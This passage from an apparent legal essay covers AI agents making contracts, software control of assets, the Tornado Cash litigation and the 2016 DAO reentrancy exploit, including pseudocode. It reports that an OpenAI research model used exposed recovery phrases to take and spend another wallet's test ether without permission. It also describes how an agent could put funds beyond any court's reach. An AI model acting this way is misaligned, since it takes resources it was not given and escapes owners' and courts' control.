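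Article 8 of the Model Law might have helped the buyers. A court would have to decide whether B2C2 "should have known" something when nobody there had yet looked at the trades, and whether the exchange's rule on irreversible orders was an agreement to exclude Article 8.

### Looking for the programmer of a language model

The majority's test depends on a court being able to trace an output back to someone's choice. B2C2's software offered ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had typed that number, and a court could ask him why. The judges said explicitly that they were dealing with deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

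Suppose instead that the café's agent, which runs on a language model, negotiates with a new supplier. The supplier's sales software mistakenly quotes €15 for a sixty-kilo sack instead of €15 per kilo, and the agent accepts. Engineers at an AI company had trained the model on an enormous amount of text, another firm had connected it to the café's accounts, and the owner had told the agent to keep the shelves full and get good prices. None of them chose to accept the offer or wrote a rule from which anyone could have predicted that the agent would accept it.

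If the judges asked what these people knew when they did their work, they would nearly always find that they knew nothing about this kind of mistake. The legal scholars Low and Mik, whom the Singapore judges quoted, had warned that looking for actual knowledge at the time of the contract would make users of automated contracting immune from the law of mistake. The majority avoided that result by looking at the programmer's purposes. With a language model, users could again be immune because there may be no relevant purpose to find.

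The difficulty would remain even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, because nobody chose that answer, whereas Boonen chose his program's fallback price. A court could still use part of the majority's approach by examining the owner's instructions and asking whether the owner found out about the cheap coffee and let the agent keep buying it.

An AI agent may also provide better evidence than Boonen's software could have. Just before accepting an offer, it might write "this price is probably an error" in its log. On the programmer test, that sentence would matter little unless a person had read it. On Mance's test, it would help show how obvious the error was. It would matter most if the law treated the agent like an employee, since courts often treat what an employee learns while making a deal as known to the employer.

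### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to a chatbot there, customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within ninety days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot's reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

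In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers should not have to check one part of it against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

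Rivers decided the case on the tort of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of its statements and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. The damages covered the extra money Moffatt had paid. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never produced the relevant ones. Commentators often cite the case when discussing whether an AI system can bind a company to a contract, a question Rivers did not decide. The decision is good evidence that a business can't disown its chatbot's statements, but weaker evidence about when a chatbot's promise becomes a term of a contract.

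### Tool, agent or party

Existing law mostly treats an AI system as a tool, so its output is the user's act, just as a letter is the act of the person who writes it. This gives the other side somebody to sue and discourages the kind of argument that Air Canada made. The strongest objection is that people usually know what their tools will do, whereas an AI agent may choose terms that its user never considered and would have refused. In its guide, UNCITRAL acknowledges the doubt about whether such outputs express the user's will at all. If the law attributes them to the user anyway, it is allocating a risk, and calling the system a tool does not explain why the user should bear all of it.

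Alternatively, courts could treat the system as an **agent with authority**. Suppose the café's owner tells the AI agent never to spend more than €1,000, and it orders coffee for €1,500. A human buyer who did this would have exceeded their actual authority. The café might still have to pay under the rule of apparent authority, which applies if the café's own conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer had permission. If the supplier knew about the limit, the café would normally owe nothing. This seems a fairer way to handle limits than asking only whose system sent the order.

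Questions of authority can arise even with simple programs. In *Quoine*, Mance wondered whether the exchange had apparent authority to commit one of the buyers to paying with bitcoin, most of which the buyer did not have. Nobody had argued the point, so he left it open.

The best objection to the agency model is that software can't take on an agent's duties. For example, a human agent who falsely claims to have authority may have to compensate the other side. If the café isn't bound by the €1,500 order because its software exceeded a limit, the supplier can't recover anything from the software. Legislators could apply the rules about authority without calling the system an agent, but they would then need to decide who pays in its place.

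On the third model, the AI system is itself a **party**. In Kolt's example of the start-up staffed by AI agents, one agent might sue a data provider that fails to deliver, and another might sue to stop a business partner from leaking confidential information. Kolt calls such systems "consumers of law". But an agent can draft and file a claim for the start-up, which can itself be the party to both the contract and the lawsuit.

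The main problem with making the AI system the party to a contract is that its promises may be worthless. A supplier that wins in court needs assets to collect, and the system has none unless the law lets it own things. The user would have an excuse not to pay, because the system would owe the debt. If the system were copied, it would also be unclear whether the original, the copy or both owed the debt. A company can already own assets and make contracts in its own name, so having an AI agent act for a company provides most of the practical benefits of making the system itself the party.

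For ordinary purchases, treating the system as a tool and adding an exception like Article 8 seems the best option at present. This keeps a solvent person responsible for each promise and stops the other side from exploiting an obvious malfunction. Rules on authority would also be useful for agents that negotiate, provided the other side can easily find out what an agent may agree to.

### Contracts between two AI agents

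If the café's agent and the supplier's agent negotiate with each other, neither section 14 of UETA nor Article 5 of the Model Law requires a human to read the result. A court would still have to find an agreement, and might have to search thousands of messages to do so.

It would first need to identify the person on each side. Technical standards now let AI agents find one another, exchange messages and prove that they have permission to use an account. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that these standards can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent, or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used. They propose registering AI agents to identified legal persons and checking each act against machine-readable legal terms. Without a system like this, the supplier might prove that an agent held valid credentials but still have to prove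 that the credentials came from the café.

The court would also have to find an offer and an acceptance. Language models negotiate in ordinary sentences, and "forty kilos at €14 should work" could be an acceptance, a counter-offer or a remark about what the owner might approve. The judge could read the exchange as a reasonable person in the coffee trade would. That is easier than interpreting code, but the parties could argue over tone and context, a problem that a web form avoids.

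The two agents must have agreed on the essential terms. If one used "forty" for kilos and the other used it for sacks, and nothing in the messages or earlier dealings favours either reading, there may be no contract at all. Each business must also have deployed its agent to make real deals. If the café was only testing its agent, a supplier with no way of knowing that could still argue that the café's conduct made the acceptance look genuine.

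Much of the evidence would be in logs that only one side holds. The Model Law doesn't require either party to disclose them, though other laws may. UNCITRAL noted that automated contracting was mainly used for routine, low-risk deals and on platforms with agreed rules, and expected AI to extend it to deals without such rules. Businesses can avoid many of these problems by signing a short agreement before their agents start negotiating. It could provide that only a message in a fixed format counts as an acceptance, that orders above a certain amount need a person's approval, and that both sides will keep complete logs.

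## How software holds and moves assets

To pay for the coffee it has bought, the café's agent needs *control* of some money. It does not need *ownership*, which is a right to an asset that other people must respect. Ownership can also exist without control, since a person who forgets the combination to a safe still owns what is inside.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had taken control of somebody else's funds. The model had run out of test currency on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. Jones (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds* that it got into another wallet using publicly exposed recovery phrases, lists of words that can regenerate a wallet's private keys. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract* that it then used the funds, without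 permission, to deploy a smart contract. Test ether isn't supposed to be worth anything, but the same method would work with real ether, because the network checks whether a signature is valid and can't check whether the signer owns the funds.

Courts in several countries treat cryptocurrency as property, and the United Kingdom's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 provides that a digital thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against somebody.

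### Bank and card accounts

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary account in the name of a person or company. The café's owner might give the agent a virtual card with a monthly limit, or connect it to the bank's software with permission to make payments. The balance is legally a debt the bank owes the café, and the agent only has credentials for giving the bank instructions.

The owner can cancel those credentials at any time. The bank can freeze the account if it suspects fraud or a court orders it to, and it can sometimes recover a mistaken payment. Card networks can also reverse disputed charges. A supplier that wins a lawsuit against the café can ask a court to make the bank pay from the café's balance. None of this requires the agent's cooperation, because the bank keeps the ledger.

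Who bears the loss is less clear when an agent makes a payment that its user would have refused. American rules protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not against transfers by a person they gave their card or login to. An AI agent is not a person, so it is unclear how that exclusion applies.

### Wallets and private keys

If a developer gives an agent a copy of a blockchain wallet's private key and keeps another, either of them can empty the wallet. The developer can instead require signatures from two out of three keys and give the agent only one. Alternatively, an exchange can keep the keys and act on its customers' instructions, which lets it freeze their accounts or reverse transfers between them, as Quoine did.

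If the agent has the only copy of the key, nobody else can move the funds. A court can order the owner to hand them over, but the owner can't comply without the key, and a judge can't imprison software for contempt. Police can seize the funds only if they get the key, for example by searching the server where the agent stores it. If the agent deletes the key, nobody can move the funds again.

The issuers of dollar-backed tokens, such as Circle and Tether, can block individual addresses. Circle did this in August 2022 to addresses that the US government had just sanctioned. No company can freeze bitcoin or ether in a private wallet. A blockchain's users can agree to change its records, as most of Ethereum's did after the theft from The DAO, but they very rarely do.

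### Smart contracts

The café could put €2,000 worth of tokens into a smart contract that lets the agent pay two named suppliers up to €700 a week and lets the owner withdraw the rest. If a fraudster tricked the agent into trying to send money elsewhere, the transaction would fail. But the code can only check information on the blockchain. If the contract is supposed to pay when the coffee arrives, someone has to report the delivery, and whoever does so has some control over the money.

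Whether anyone can freeze or recover the funds depends on whether anyone can change the code. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes a common design in which a "proxy" contract keeps the users' data and balances, while a separate contract contains the rules. An administrator can connect the proxy to new rules, which might include a power to freeze accounts, and a court can order the administrator to make such a change. Developers who deploy a contract without a proxy cannot make it upgradeable later. If they also gave themselves no special powers in the original code, they can only use the contract on the same terms as everyone else.

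### Keys in sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data, even from the operator of the machine. An agent's software can generate a private key there and use it to sign transactions without the operator seeing it. The processor can also produce a signed statement of which program is running, so outsiders can check that the operator has not substituted a different one. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) recommends this kind of hardware for transactions between AI agents.

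The operator can't take the key back but can usually switch off the machine. This stops the agent from spending the money but doesn't return it to anyone, and a court order to the operator could achieve no more. Anyone who can update the program may still have control, and the key's secrecy depends on the security of the chip. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD's secure hardware by attaching inexpensive equipment to a computer's memory. A designer who wants the funds to be recoverable has to arrange it in advance, for example by having the program send them to a trustee after a year of inactivity.

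### How payment protocols record permission

A seller or bank that receives a payment from an agent needs evidence that the user allowed it. Demand for such evidence is growing, since both OpenAI and Google now offer wallet features. *ChatGPT Wallet vs. Google Gemini* (Ishtiaque, 2026) compares these features. Several companies have published protocols (shared formats and procedures) for agents' payments.

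Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. If the café's owner is present, the agent fills a basket and the owner signs a mandate for those exact items at that price. If the owner will be away, they can sign a mandate in advance, perhaps for up to fifty kilos of coffee at no more than €16 a kilo before Friday. Another mandate records, for the bank or card network, that an agent was involved and whether the owner was present. If the owner disputes the charge, the parties can compare the purchase with what the owner signed.

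OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. Under the protocol, the seller never sees the card number and instead receives a payment token. The token works only for that seller, up to a set amount and until a set time, but it contains less information about what the user wanted to buy.

Coinbase's x402 protocol suits small payments between programs. A program requests data from a website, and the site returns a price. The program signs a transfer, usually of dollar-backed tokens, and sends its request again. The signature proves that someone or something used the wallet's key, but not that a person approved the payment.

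Mandates could help with the problem of authority, because they let a supplier read the agent's spending limit. But if a barista signs one on the café's tablet, the protocol will produce a valid record of a permission the barista had no power to give.

Muttoni and Zhao propose a protocol for agents to license data and creative work to each other. The agents negotiate terms in a standard format, and the buyer's agent accepts by creating a permanent blockchain token that contains the terms. Muttoni and Zhao also say that a "legal wrapper" would create legal personhood for agents, but a contract can't turn one of its parties into a legal person.

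### Truth Terminal

The best-known AI system with a cryptocurrency fortune is Truth Terminal, an experimental language model that posts on X. Andy Ayrey, a researcher from New Zealand, developed it from one of Meta's open Llama models. On 9 July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address that Truth Terminal had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. That October, crypto traders created a token called GOAT in response to Truth Terminal's posts, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Arkham (2024) reported that the total value of all GOAT tokens passed $300 million within six days of launch. Truth Terminal held 1.93 million of them in its wallet, and some people began calling it the first AI millionaire.

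People, however, controlled the money. Truth Terminal needed human help to create a wallet, and IQ.wiki quotes a post in which Ayrey said that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust. But according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, withdrawals needed the approval of both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey also arranged the private sale of Truth Terminal's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer held them responsibly.

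Truth Terminal was not a legal person, so Ayrey probably held legal title to the assets in 2024, although he may have owed duties to use them for the project. Moving them into a trust would make the trustee their legal owner. The trustee could spend them on the project, but Truth Terminal could not sue if the trustee spent them on something else.

Truth Terminal did influence Ayrey. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he said that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". But he also described choosing among its possible outputs, so the posts that made the money were partly his work.

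### Van Loon and the Tornado Cash contracts

A court could give orders to the people who controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, whereas the American case *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned software that nobody controlled.

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits 100 ether, for example, in a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret key. The key later lets the user withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. If enough people use the pool, it is hard to tell which deposit the money came from. The developers could originally change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

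North Korean hackers laundered stolen cryptocurrency through the pools, and in August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. Six users sued, lost in the trial court, and won in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in November 2024. The main statute behind the sanctions, passed in 1977, allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024), writing for the three judges, held that the pool contracts that no one could change were not property.

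Willett reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that owning something requires at least some dominion over it. One of an owner's most important rights is to exclude other people. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, and even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their deposits while the sanctions were in force.

The Treasury replied that its regulations counted contracts and services as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that a user of the pools was dealing with "just software code". The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can change the stock or unplug it. The ticket machine in Lord Denning's case could make an offer because it too had an owner, who had put it there and could take it away. Willett also rejected the services argument, because he saw the pools as tools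 people use to provide a service.

His step from control to ownership is open to question. People can own things beyond their reach, such as a ring at the bottom of the sea, because the right to exclude others does not depend on being able to exclude them. But the ring's owner could recover it if someone brought it up, whereas the developers had permanently given up control of the pool contracts and nobody else could ever gain it, so a right over the contracts could never be exercised.

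The decision is also narrow. It covers the pools' code but not the ether inside them, which depositors own because they can withdraw it. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could sanction. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's commentary, notes that many DAOs keep some control over their networks and that the court's reasoning would probably not protect those DAOs.

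In March 2025, the Treasury asked the trial court to limit its judgment to the unchangeable contracts or to wait, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group. Three days later, the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list entirely, as it confirmed in a notice to the court, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2025). The court still entered judgment against the Treasury in April. In July, another appeals court set aside a Florida ruling that had upheld the sanctions, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. The Supreme Court has never considered the question.

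### Assets that a court can't reach

When an AI agent controls an asset, a court can usually still identify an owner. If an agent earns ether by selling a company's services, the law would probably attribute the sales to the company, and the company would own the ether even if only the agent could move it. A court could order the company to transfer the ether, but the company might be unable to obey. The Tornado Cash pools had no owner to whom a court could give such an order. An AI agent could deploy a similar unchangeable contract, which would keep running after the agent was shut down.

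Making the AI system the owner would not solve this. Hadfield and Koh point out that if an AI agent had legal personhood, a court would have to be able to seize its assets to pay damages, and a key sealed in hardware can prevent that.

Governments can also pursue the people behind the code. American prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) notes that Tornado Cash never directly took custody of users' funds, but that Storm and his co-founders could profit from owning its tokens. In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm on a money-transmitting charge and could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), he has asked the judge to acquit him, and a retrial on the undecided charges is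 due to begin on 26 April 2027.

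## The DAO exploit of 2016 and how it was reversed

The DAO, an investment fund that launched on Ethereum in 2016, ran on code that nobody could edit, like that of the Tornado Cash pools. In June of that year, someone used a flaw in the code to take about 3.7 million ether. The investors couldn't fix the code in time, so most of Ethereum's users changed Ethereum's ledger instead.

### A fund without managers

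Slock.it, a small blockchain company, designed The DAO as a venture capital fund that would need no managers. Investors would vote on where the money went, and a smart contract of about 900 lines would pay it out. According to DuPont's *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (2017), several anonymous people put the code on the blockchain on 30 April 2016. For the next 28 days, anyone could send ether to the contract and receive DAO tokens, initially at 100 tokens per ether. An estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people sent almost 12 million ether, about 14% of all the ether in existence. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, valued the sum at more than $150 million. DuPont's figure is $250 million, roughly what the ether was worth in mid-June, when its price was higher.

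Anyone who put down a refundable deposit could propose a project. Token holders would debate it for at least two weeks and then vote. Those with more tokens had more votes. The most popular idea was to hire Slock.it itself to build smart locks for people who rent out their homes, with the fund earning a fee on each use. Some investors worried about the conflict of interest.

Token holders could fund a project only if its address was on a list kept by twelve curators, who included Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin. The list gave some protection against someone buying most of the tokens and voting to pay themselves the whole fund.

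Holders who disagreed with the majority could also leave through a *split*. They proposed a new curator, waited seven days, and moved their share of the ether into a "child DAO", a new fund with the same rules. No ether could leave the child DAO during its own creation period, which lasted about 27 days.

Buterin originally imagined organisations run jointly by people and software "robots". In The DAO, the software only applied fixed rules, and people made all the judgements.

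### The flaw in the split procedure

Between 5 and 9 June, programmers publicised a type of bug that let an attacker withdraw money repeatedly before a contract updated its records. On 12 June, Slock.it announced that no funds were at risk and that the next version of the software would fix the problem. But the company did not control the fund, so token holders would have to vote for the new version after a two-week review. The attack began on 17 June, five days after the announcement.

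Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft to the function that carried out splits. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
split(holder):
    share = tokens[holder] * saved_fund / saved_total_tokens
    send share to the child DAO
    send any reward to holder      # runs the holder's own code
    tokens[holder] = 0
```

On Ethereum, the holder can itself be a smart contract, and a payment to a smart contract can set off its code. The attacker wrote a contract with this response:

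```
on receiving a payment:
    if split has run fewer than N times:
        call split again
```

When the DAO's function paid the attacker's reward, it paused while the attacker's code ran. That code called the function again before the first call had removed the attacker's tokens from the record, so the function sent the same share again. Programmers call this a *reentrancy* bug. The attack worked even if the reward was zero, because an empty payment still ran the attacker's code.

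Suppose that The DAO has 1,000 ether and 100,000 tokens, and that the attacker owns 1,000 of the tokens. An honest split would move 10 ether. If the attacker's contract stops after three calls, the run looks like this:

| Step | Ether in The DAO | Ether in the child DAO | Attacker's tokens on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The first call sends the share | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
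| The second call starts inside the first and sends it again | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| The third call starts inside the second and sends it again | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |
| All three calls finish | 970 | 30 | 0 |

The share stays at 10 ether each time because the function calculates it from saved figures, not from the fund's current balance. If the programmers had put the last line before the two payments, there would have been no tokens left by the second call, and it would have sent nothing. The real attacker also got around the last line by moving the tokens to another account before the calls finished, and could then use them again.

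The attacker moved 3,689,577 ether in total, about 30% of the fund. Morris put the loss at more than $60 million. Later estimates were lower because the price of ether fell from $20 to $15, according to Junion's *The DAO hack* (2021).

### Time to respond

The attacker did not have the ether yet. Only the reward payments went to the attacker's own contract, while the shares went into a child DAO with a 27-day creation period. Buterin pointed this out on the day of the attack in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), where he told users to "sit tight and remain calm". Even after the 27 days, the attacker could only begin the process of withdrawing the ether.

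The first warning came from a Reddit user. Within hours, a member of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, had brought the main developers into a private chat. They asked the big exchanges to stop trading ether so that the attacker couldn't sell any. Some exchanges resisted because they feared a panic, but the major ones eventually agreed. DuPont observes that an organisation meant to replace human negotiation with code now relied on personal contacts.

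A group of friendly hackers then used the same flaw to drain the rest of the fund into their own child DAO. Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer science blog, put the original value of these funds at around $100 million. It called the hackers' fund the "Whitehat DAO" and the attacker's the "Dark DAO". Both drains used the same technique and left the same kind of entries on the ledger, but people called one a theft and the other a rescue because of what they expected each side to do with the money. However, the waiting period applied to the rescuers too, and the attacker had joined other investors' splits to attack those as well.

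### The failed soft fork

At the time, computers called miners added new blocks to Ethereum's ledger. They ran the programs in each transaction and collected fees for the computation, which Ethereum measures in units of "gas".

The developers first planned a *soft fork*, a tightening of the rules that works if most miners adopt it. Miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would leave every existing entry unchanged and give people time to think. Szilágyi's *DAO Wars* (2016) explained that miners could vote for the freeze by lowering the limit on gas in each block. The freeze would take effect if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000. Because the freeze would also trap investors who had split off honestly, the developers planned a later update to exempt them. Hacking Distributed calculated that if the attacker's share stayed frozen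 permanently, investors could get back 0.70 ether for each ether invested.

On 28 June, the blog showed how someone could cripple the network under the new rule. An attacker could send a transaction that required a million pointless calculations and then tried to take ether from the Dark DAO. A miner would have to do all the calculations before discovering that the transaction broke the rule, and would then have to discard it without collecting a fee. With enough of these transactions, miners would produce mostly empty blocks. Screening the code beforehand would not reliably prevent the attack, because a program can disguise which address it will call.

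In *Security Alert*, the Ethereum Foundation's Lange (2016) advised miners to vote against the soft fork, and the developers abandoned it. A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the soft fork's weakness would affect any attempt by miners to block transactions based on what the transactions' code does.

### The hard fork

The remaining option was a *hard fork*, a change to the rules or records that splits off anyone who doesn't adopt it. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote on behalf of the Foundation's developers that "no decision is the right one", and that neither the Foundation nor any other single entity could make it. The developers would use an online poll, Carbonvote, to decide whether Geth, the Foundation's software for running Ethereum, would adopt the fork by default. Carbonvote weighted votes by how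 much ether each voter held. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports 87% support, though the votes represented only a small share of all ether.

On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the updated software moved about 12 million ether from a list of accounts, including the Dark DAO and the Whitehat DAO, to a refund contract. No private key holder had signed for the transfer, which Buterin described in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) as an "irregular state change". About 85% of miners were using the new version. Token holders had already exchanged their tokens for about 4.5 million ether, at the original rate of 100 tokens per ether.

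The fork did not erase the attack or anyone else's transactions, although people often call it a rollback. An actual rollback took place in August 2026 on Cronos, a blockchain with close ties to the exchange Crypto.com. After an exploit, its validators, who do the job that miners did on Ethereum, restored the ledger to an earlier state. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) reports that they discarded 10,961 blocks, including nearly two hours of unrelated transactions. By July 2016, a rollback on Ethereum would have erased more than a month of unrelated transactions.

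Some investors never collected their refunds. DL News reported in January 2026 that about 75,000 ether, then worth over $220 million, remained unclaimed, and that its managers would use it to improve Ethereum's security. According to Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026), they planned to earn an estimated $8 million a year from most of the ether and give the proceeds to security researchers and developers.

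### Two accounts of the same ledger

A minority kept the original chain running and named it Ethereum Classic. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin confirmed that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now had it on both chains. The old private keys worked on both, which caused trouble for users because anybody could copy a payment signed on one chain to the other, where it would also be valid.

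The Ethereum Classic community published a declaration of independence, in which they complained that the Foundation had rushed the fork and had relied on Carbonvote after calling it unofficial. They also argued that one ether was no longer as good as another if people could take back a user's ether because they disapproved of how the user got it. On the Ethereum Classic chain, the refund never happened and the attacker's child DAO kept its 3.6 million ether.

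Before the fork, there was a single ledger, and everyone agreed on its entries. They disagreed about whether the attacker *owned* the ether in the Dark DAO or merely controlled it, which the entries couldn't settle. In a letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the ether a legitimate reward for using a feature of the code. Most investors thought it still belonged to them.

People on both sides of the Ethereum dispute knew what had happened, but they had different criteria for ownership. The Ethereum Classic community accepted any balance that resulted from valid transactions. Most Ethereum users normally did the same, but made an exception for a large and obvious theft. The dispute therefore differs from Smith's example of the fake dollars in Albania, where the Albanians would change their minds if they learned about the forger.

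After the fork, each group had a ledger that met its criteria. An engineer could check that both were internally consistent, but not which was the "real" Ethereum, because they share every block before 1,920,000. That depended on which ledger miners extended, which software users ran, and which coins exchanges listed and under what names. Most of them chose the forked chain, so it kept the name Ethereum and investors could spend their refunds. Enough people chose the other chain that its coins also had a price. No court decided who owned the disputed ether, so the legal question remained open on both chains.

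How freely the majority chose is debatable. *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, 2018) distinguishes governance by rules in a blockchain's code from governance by people outside it, using The DAO as a case study. DuPont credits the outcome partly to the political influence of Buterin and the Foundation. Popular software also accepted the fork by default, and many users never change default settings. But the same software let users reject the fork, and the Foundation could not stop Ethereum Classic from surviving. The Foundation's leaders greatly influenced what people recognised, but they could not dictate it.

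### The SEC's report

In July 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, announced that DAO tokens were securities (SEC, 2017). Issuers generally have to register securities, such as shares and bonds, before selling them. The SEC said that whether something is a security depends on the "economic realities" of the transaction, regardless of the technology or terminology used. It decided not to bring charges.

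The SEC applied the Supreme Court's 1946 test, under which an arrangement is an investment contract, one kind of security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC found that voting gave The DAO's token holders little real control, because the curators decided which proposals they could vote on, and the holders were too scattered and anonymous to organise. It also noted that Slock.it's founders had stepped in after the attack, as managers would. The DAO's supporters could argue instead that token holders ran the fund themselves by voting. Jentzsch, the Slock.it founder who wrote the design paper, told DuPont that he thought of The DAO as a very large joint bank account.

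The SEC's conclusion fits Almäng's point that a status can follow from a general description that people accept. The tokens met the legal description of a security from the day the contract issued them, even if neither the programmers nor the buyers thought of them as securities. American securities law applied to the sale regardless of which of the two ledgers miners and exchanges chose.

### Whether a faster organisation would leave the same opening

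The fund's voting system contributed almost nothing to the reversal, since even a bug fix needed a two-week review. The waiting period before the attacker could withdraw the ether mattered much more, because the hard fork came 33 days after the attack. About a week and a half of that time went to a plan that failed.

The ether was also still in a short list of accounts, and no innocent third party had received any of it. Mance gave a similar reason for undoing the trades in *Quoine*. The DAO's token balances separately recorded who should get a refund. Ethereum was small enough for a few developers to contact the major exchanges in one night, and the fund held so much ether that many users had a reason to care.

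Buterin seems to have recognised how unusual this was. On the day of the attack, he advised developers not to put more than about $10 million in a contract. He made an exception for systems whose value depended on social consensus outside Ethereum, because their users could more easily agree to correct a mistake.

Later thefts have left less time to respond. In October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance across ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Binance said that a developer's compromised laptop was probably to blame (Roberts, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*, 2026). Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion of their dollar-backed tokens within 40 minutes of the main theft. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has emergency powers and recovered another $30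 million (Brooks, *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, 2026).

At the end of October, the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. They had been willing to accept a loss for that protection, in one case exchanging $325 million in Tether's tokens for ether worth about $285 million, according to *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026).

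Validators on Cronos could still act quickly. According to White's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, the network had relatively few of them, and Crypto.com controlled many. Their rollback reversed about $111 million of the losses, by Daodu's figures, but not the $9 million that had already moved to another blockchain.

An organisation run by AI agents could easily be more like the Binance hackers than The DAO. Suppose its agents keep ether in thousands of wallets on several blockchains and buy data and computing power every few seconds. If a fault or a theft goes unnoticed for a day, much of the money will belong to innocent suppliers. A hard fork that took it back would harm them, and users of one blockchain can't change the records of another. Users would probably also be reluctant to split their network over an organisation that held a tiny fraction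 of its currency.

But speed matters less if the organisation keeps its money in a bank or in dollar-backed tokens, which the bank or issuer can freeze. Defenders can also use AI agents, perhaps to spot an unusual withdrawal and pause a contract before a person reads the alert. Courts can award damages long after a transaction, if somebody can pay.

The organisation's designers could preserve some of the chance to intervene that The DAO had by making large transfers wait a week while small purchases go through immediately. Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto's Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026) describes a digital-asset industry that has spent years trying to remove the delays and controls of ordinary finance. A week's delay would be of little use unless someone was watching and had the power to cancel the transfer.

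## Whether code can replace law

The slogan "code is law" has two meanings, and both came up in the argument over the Ethereum fork. Lawrence Lessig, the American law professor who made the phrase famous, meant that software limits what people can do, much as law does. Many blockchain users mean that users agree to whatever a program permits, so nobody can complain about the result. Lessig's claim is plainly true of The DAO, whose code determined where the ether went. The second claim is harder to defend, because it would make the attacker the ether's rightful owner.

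### Lessig's claim about regulation

Tech Insider's *The Code Is the Law* reproduces a 1999 column in which Lessig argued that the architecture of the internet matters as much as law for people's liberties online. In 1995, a new version of the Netscape browser introduced cookies, which make website visitors easier to track, and hardly anyone noticed. When Intel announced a chip with a built-in digital ID in 1999, there was an outcry, which Lessig called progress because people had begun to see that technical designs had political effects.

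Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, noted that America's founders feared a powerful federal government and that John Stuart Mill feared the pressure of social norms. He thought that people in the age of cyberspace were so worried about government that they overlooked how code regulated them.

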